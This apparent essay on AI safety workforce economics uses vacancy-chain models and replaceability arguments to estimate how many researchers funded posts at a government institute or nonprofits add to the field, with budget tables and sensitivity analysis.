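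Hiring managers who name their second choice could also record whether that person already worked in AI safety and, if there was no acceptable runner-up, how much longer the search would have taken. The extra search time matters because few posts stay empty for ever. If the employer would have found someone equally good after another four months, the hire adds four months of work in that post, far less than a new career in the field.

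Employers can use declined offers, rather than guesses, to test whether they could fill a post without their first choice. When a first choice says no, the employer must hire the runner-up, search again or leave the post empty. If 20 candidates decline and employers fill 15 of the posts with runners-up within a month, most similar posts whose first choice accepted would probably have been filled without that person. Posts that people turn down may be less attractive than average, so the share across all posts could be higher. Any employer that keeps its hiring records could check this for the past three years in an afternoon.

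## Estimating how many researchers a set of new posts adds

How many newcomers a post brings in depends partly on what happens to the jobs that transferring researchers leave behind. Filling one of those jobs can open another, creating a vacancy chain. For example, a chain can start with a new post at a government institute and end with a physicist joining a nonprofit that has never dealt with the institute. The sociologist Harrison White analysed these chains in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970). *Job Vacancy Chains in Metropolitan Labor Markets* (Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson, 2002) lists later applications of the idea, including to clergy, football coaches and orchestras.

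### How a vacancy chain works

Suppose every opening in AI safety has one of three outcomes. With probability t, a transfer takes the job and leaves another one open. With probability n, a newcomer takes it and the chain ends. With probability l, the job lapses unfilled and the chain also ends. The three probabilities add up to 1.

Let C be the average number of openings in a chain, including the new post. There is always one opening, and with probability t a transfer leaves a job that starts a chain of the same average length. Therefore

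C = 1 + tC, which gives C = 1 / (1 − t).

Let N be the probability that the chain ends with a newcomer. Either a newcomer takes the first job, or a transfer takes it and the rest of the chain has the same probability N of ending with a newcomer:

N = n + tN, which gives N = n / (1 − t) = n / (n + l).

With t = 0.7, n = 0.2 and l = 0.1, a chain has on average 3.3 openings and brings in 0.67 newcomers. A hundred new posts would lead to about 333 openings in total, of which transfers fill 233, newcomers fill 67 and 33 lapse. The new employer's staff list would show mostly transfers, even though the field had grown by 67 people.

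If half of those newcomers would have entered the field anyway, the net addition is 0.33 per post. This assumes that nobody else takes the jobs they would have had. But a graduate who turns down a nonprofit to join the institute leaves an opening at the nonprofit, much as a transfer does. If employers refill such jobs at the usual rates, that half of the newcomers should be counted as transfers, which makes t 0.8, n 0.1 and the net addition 0.5. The estimate of 0.33 applies to people who would otherwise have done independent research on their savings, and 0.5 applies to people with other job offers.

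N depends only on the ratio of n to l. If no job ever lapsed, every chain would end with a newcomer, even if transfers filled 95% of openings. The lapse rate therefore matters at least as much as the share of transfers, but few employers record it.

The best evidence on lapses comes from Germany, where Schoefer and Mercan (2019), in *Jobs and Matches*, found that employers described 56% of their openings as replacements for people who had left. At West German workplaces with at least 50 staff, each extra resignation led to 0.74 to 1.0 extra hires, which suggests that 0% to 26% of vacated jobs lapse. If two in nine hires are newcomers, as in the example above, N falls from 1 to 0.39 as the lapse rate rises from 0% to 26%. The rate in AI safety may be higher, because many nonprofits are small and some grants depend on a particular researcher.

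### Where the simple model fails

The probabilities vary by job. In American data from 1987 to 1993, Persky and colleagues found that people who already had jobs in the area filled 73% of openings in the best-paid group, but about 35% in the worst-paid. Chains that began with a well-paid job had about 3.5 openings, compared with 1.5 for the worst-paid jobs. Senior and junior jobs in AI safety probably differ in the same way.

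The model also treats each chain as independent of the others, but fifty posts advertised at once might use up the suitable candidates and leave other employers unable to refill their jobs. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement hiring means job vacancies beget more vacancies* describes a model in which extra vacancies can either reduce or increase hiring by other firms. More competition for workers makes hiring costlier, but the people who move leave jobs that their old employers want to refill. Schoefer and Mercan reviewed 15 studies and found that extra hiring by some employers displaced little hiring by others in the short run. Those studies covered ordinary labour markets, where candidates are easier to find than senior alignment researchers.

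Schoefer and Mercan also discuss an objection by the economist Robert Hall. If unemployment is stable, someone must lose a job for each unemployed person who finds one, so hiring an unemployed person does not really end a chain. The same problem arises in AI safety if donors have a fixed budget. A funder who pays for 50 posts by cutting 50 grants elsewhere starts 50 chains but also closes 50 jobs.

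Chains also take time. Assuming each opening takes four months to fill, the newcomer in the example arrives about 13 months after the new post opens. One AISI advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, asks applicants to be available for at least 24 months. A funder who counted newcomers after a year would miss many of those such a post eventually brought in.

A funder can estimate the probabilities without tracing whole chains. Persky and colleagues considered tracing almost impossible because it is hard to find out who took over a particular person's old job, so they combined a sample of unrelated job changes into average chains. A funder could do the same by asking 50 recent hires across the field where they came from, and asking employers what happened to 50 jobs that people had left.

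### A budget for 50 posts

An employer that has filled its posts knows where its own recruits came from. The chain formula is then only needed for the jobs that the transfers left. Let h be the share of hires who are newcomers, a the share of newcomers who would have entered anyway, and v the average number of newcomers that each job left by a transfer eventually brings in. Then

net addition per hire = (1 − a) × [h + (1 − h) × v].

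The first term in the brackets counts newcomers hired directly, and the second counts those hired further down the chain. The formula leans towards a low estimate because it assumes that nobody takes the jobs that newcomers would otherwise have had.

A budget for 50 posts could fund senior posts at a government institute, junior posts at a nonprofit, or a team of 17 seniors who supervise 33 juniors. Estimating how many researchers each option adds requires somewhat different data.

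| Version | Data to gather |
|---|---|
| Senior posts | Each recruit's previous job; whether the old employer refilled it within a year, and with whom; how many juniors the recruit supervised there |
| Junior posts | Other offers that each recruit had; what the rejected finalists are doing 18 months later; how many juniors the nonprofit's senior staff have time for |
| Mixed team | All of the above, plus how many juniors each senior is actually supervising after six months |

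Nobody has published these data for AI safety, so every figure in the next table is an assumption. For the mixed team, the senior column applies to seniors and the junior column to juniors, except that the team's own seniors supervise all 33 juniors.

| Assumption | Senior posts: central (range) | Junior posts: central (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers among hires (h) | 30% (10–60%) | 80% (60–95%) |
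| Newcomers who would have entered anyway (a) | 30% (10–60%) | 50% (30–80%) |
| Newcomers per job left by a transfer (v) | 0.5 (0.2–0.8) | 0.8 (0.5–0.95) |
| Supervision | Each old job that lapses had one junior (0–2) | The nonprofit can supervise 30 of the 50 (20–50) |
| Yearly cost per filled post | £250,000 | £100,000 |

A little evidence supports some of these figures. Three of the seven early AISI recruits whose backgrounds Hogarth described were transfers, which is why the range for senior newcomers goes up to 60%. At least 37% of one MATS cohort would have been doing alignment research anyway, so 50% is plausible for juniors.

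The assumed cost of a senior post, £250,000 a year, is about halfway between AISI's senior pay and its budget per employee. AISI's advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* offers £125,000 to £145,000 at the two highest levels it lists, and the pension adds about £20,000. Dividing AISI's £66 million a year by its roughly 200 staff gives £330,000 each, but that includes grants and computing. At the junior level, AISI pays £65,000 to £75,000, while The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research associate posts at £45,505 to £51,465. Overheads and computing could bring the cost of either junior post to about £100,000. A nonprofit that paid what METR does would spend about three times that on salary alone.

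#### The results

On the central assumptions, the 50 senior hires include 15 newcomers and 35 transfers. The formula gives 0.455 added researchers per hire, or about 22.8 in total. But half of the chains that the 35 transfers start will end in a lapse, which closes 17 or 18 jobs. If each of those jobs included supervising one junior, the field would also lose that many junior places. Each lost place removes 0.48 of a researcher, the same number that a new junior post adds. The total loss would be about 8.4 researchers, so the 50 senior posts would add about 14.

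Fifty junior hires would add 24 people, but the nonprofit can supervise only 30 of them, who would add 14. The mixed team would add about 24, or 21 after subtracting the junior places that its seniors leave behind.

| Version | Posts filled | Researchers added | Yearly cost | Yearly cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior posts | 50 | 14 | £12.5 million | £870,000 |
| Junior posts | 30 | 14 | £3.0 million | £210,000 |
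| Mixed team | 50 | 21 | £7.6 million | £360,000 |

The junior posts look cheapest partly because someone else pays the supervisors. If each junior takes up a fifth of the time of a senior who costs £250,000, the cost per added researcher rises to about £310,000. The mixed team adds more people because it pays for its own supervision and can fill every post. If each of its seniors could manage only one junior, it would lose much of this advantage, employing 34 people and adding about 13, at roughly £460,000 each.

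#### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows which data are most worth collecting. The next table gives the estimates for each version as its most influential input varies across its assumed range and the other inputs stay fixed.

| Version | Most influential input | Researchers added | Yearly cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior posts | Newcomers per job left by a transfer: 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 to 27 | £6.4 million to £470,000 |
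| Junior posts | Newcomers who would have entered anyway: 80% to 30% | 6 to 20 | £520,000 to £150,000 |
| Mixed team | The same, for its juniors: 80% to 30% | 13 to 26 | £580,000 to £290,000 |

For senior posts, a funder should therefore start by asking the old employers what they did with the jobs the hires left. A few emails could establish whether the institute's posts cost about half a million pounds per added researcher or several million. The share of newcomers among the institute's own hires is much easier to find out but affects the estimate less. Raising it from 10% to 60% raises the estimate from 8 added researchers to 23.

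For junior posts, the total depends as much on how many people the nonprofit can supervise as on the share who would have entered the field anyway. If it could supervise 20 juniors, the posts would add 10 people, and if it could supervise all 50, they would add 24. The cost per added researcher would stay the same, as long as the nonprofit doesn't spend the money budgeted for posts it leaves unfilled.

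The estimate for juniors may also be too low. Where employers turn away many suitable applicants, someone else will probably take the job a recruit would otherwise have had. Counting those recruits as transfers raises the net addition from 0.48 to 0.8 researchers per hire, so the 30 juniors add 24 people at £125,000 each. The same change makes little difference for senior posts, because fewer of the newcomers would have entered the field anyway and employers are less likely to refill a senior job when someone leaves.

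The field would shrink by 29 people if every input for the senior posts took its worst value, and grow by 41 if every input took its best. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but such a wide range is a good reason not to put much weight on the central figure of 14 until someone has collected the data.

### What a transfer is worth when it adds nobody

A transfer that adds nobody may still let the researcher do more useful work, as Geoffrey Irving argues in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the work he would have wanted to do seemed to fit better inside a lab, a view he now calls a bad take.

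Irving accepts that some research is easiest at a lab, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or complete access to the internals of the newest models. Researchers with this access can easily come to think that the work it allows matters most. Irving thinks this tendency, along with culture and some groupthink, has left the labs' safety teams with a fairly narrow set of strategies. It isn't clear that those strategies will be enough, and independent organisations could try others.

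The argument is strongest when very few people work on the neglected approaches. Suppose 90 researchers work on the labs' favourite approaches and 10 work on everything else. If five move from the first group to the second, the first shrinks by less than 6% and the second grows by 50%. The move is worthwhile if work on the favourite approaches has reached diminishing returns and the neglected ones have a real chance of working.

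The labs may instead neglect some strategies because their researchers have looked at them and found them unpromising. Irving's essay does not name any strategies or compare their prospects, and he was about to start an independent organisation. A funder could test his argument by asking a researcher who transfers what they plan to work on, and whether their old employer refused to support it or never considered it.

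Irving's other reason is that governments need people who understand the technology. Within days of his arrival at AISI, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He also reports that British officials and other governments took up AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model. When AISI began studying AI control (ways to limit the harm that an untrustworthy model can do), no developer had such protections, so AISI's researchers had to simulate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors for this purpose. This doesn't prove that AISI's research led the companies to act, and Irving was advertising his own job when he wrote about it. But even one researcher can make a large difference to a government with few people who can check a company's technical claims.

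#### What a transfer costs

Researchers who leave a lab usually lose some access to its models, but those who join AISI lose less than those who join most nonprofits. According to the annual report of DSIT, the government department that runs AISI, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. But testing a finished model is different from changing how a company trains it, and Irving's exception for full-scale training still applies.

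Transfers can also break up teams. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes technology firms spending billions to hire the star staff of start-ups without buying the companies. Something similar can happen to a safety nonprofit on a much smaller budget. If the head of a five-person team leaves, the other four may spend months looking for a new direction. The founding of Resolution took several people from AISI's alignment team in one year, so Resolution's research has to make up for whatever that team could no longer do.

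Hiring also uses up working time. Suppose a researcher who transfers takes four months off between jobs, as Irving did, two former colleagues each lose three months of useful work, and interviews and trials take another month of people's time. The move then loses 11 months of work. To make up for this, the researcher's work has to be at least 46% more valuable in the new job than in the old one if they stay for two years, or 18% if they stay for five. A funder should therefore be more willing to pay for a transfer if the researcher intends to stay.

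### The debate about replaceability

For more than a decade, 80,000 Hours has discussed the closely related question of how much difference a person makes by taking a job that somebody else could have done. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have performed many of them, so the first surgeon's true impact is less than 100 lives saved.

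80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says it is usually wrong to conclude, as some readers had, that taking a competitive job achieves almost nothing, and apologises for sometimes presenting replaceability too simply. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, or the runner-up might be much worse. If the runner-up is good, they are free to do something useful elsewhere. The article advises candidates to ask what the employer would do without them.

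80,000 Hours' economic analysis *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* tries to estimate how many extra jobs are created when one more person wants to work in a field. In a simple market, the number is between zero and one. It is near zero where regulators fix the number of places, as with medical schools. It may be between 0.5 and 1 for charities, whose staff are reluctant to leave when pay falls a little. It is close to one for a very specialised employer that hires anyone who meets its standard. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave a typical range of 0.2 to 0.8 in a reply to Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

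These figures are for adding a person, whereas a budget for posts adds demand. With supply elasticity s and demand elasticity e, one more willing worker adds e / (s + e) jobs and one more post adds s / (s + e), which together sum to one. If s is 0.2 and e is 0.5, training a suitable person adds 0.71 of a job and funding a post adds 0.29. If s is 2 instead, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. Funding a post therefore adds more than training a person when there is a long queue of good applicants, and less when suitable people are scarce.

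#### How much better is the best applicant?

Even if someone else would have filled the post, they may have done the work less well. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated pools of applicants to estimate how far the best was ahead of the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height does, the gap settled at around 0.3 standard deviations in large pools. When it followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the gap grew as more people applied, so the best candidate for a competitive job can be very hard to replace.

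The gap between successive applicants matters less when an employer hires many people at once. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. With 50 similar posts, the gap between the last person hired and the first rejected would be even smaller. The argument about exceptional candidates is therefore a poor reason to think that a typical hire in a large round is irreplaceable, though it may apply to the person who leads the team.

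80,000 Hours did not know which distribution describes real jobs, but suspected that difficult creative work, such as research, has the larger gaps. Errors in judging applicants also shrink the real difference between the top two. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. An employer that is certain its first choice was far better than the runner-up may therefore be wrong.

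The number of researchers a post adds also depends on the runner-up's next job. According to *Replaceability with differing priorities*, someone who takes a job from an equally suitable candidate may mostly be contributing to whatever that candidate cares about, since the candidate is now free to pursue it. If the runner-up for an evaluation job joins a different safety nonprofit, both people work in safety, but if the runner-up joins a team that makes models more capable, only the person hired does.

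*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* describes two views on whether more people should apply for jobs in effective altruism. One is that they should, because performance varies widely and employers gain from a larger choice. The other is that most jobs already have qualified applicants and that encouraging more people wastes their early careers. In a survey it discusses, 353 people had applied to effective altruist organisations and 207 worked at one. In AI safety, the first view could be right about research leads and the second about junior posts with hundreds of good applicants.

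### Common errors of judgement

With the chain of 3.3 openings, 100 new posts add 67 newcomers, and 33 jobs lapse. The most tempting mistake is to treat the share of transfers among hires as the share of posts that add nobody, which would lead a funder to expect only 20 or 30 newcomers. A funder who instead assumed that old employers always refill their jobs would expect 100 and overlook the lapsed jobs.

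Chains also make it easy for two funders to count the same newcomer. If AISI hires a researcher from a nonprofit and the nonprofit replaces them with a physicist, AISI and the nonprofit's donor can both claim to have added the physicist. They should agree in advance on how to divide the credit.

Some posts would have existed without the funder. Persky and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary Chicago factory that creates 100 jobs. After they subtract the local jobs it displaces, the jobs that would have appeared anyway and those that go to commuters, only 62 remain. A safety funder should make a similar subtraction before tracing the job chains. If another donor would have paid for 20 of the 50 posts, the funder has created 30, unless that donor's money now pays for other safety work.

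Managers can also try to increase the number of newcomers they hire rather than the number of researchers the field gains. An institute that wants to report more newcomers could reject every applicant from a safety nonprofit, even when the nonprofit has a good deputy ready to take over and a physicist ready to replace the deputy. Hiring the nonprofit's researcher would add just as many people to the field, because the physicist would join it, and would give the institute someone who could supervise from the first week.
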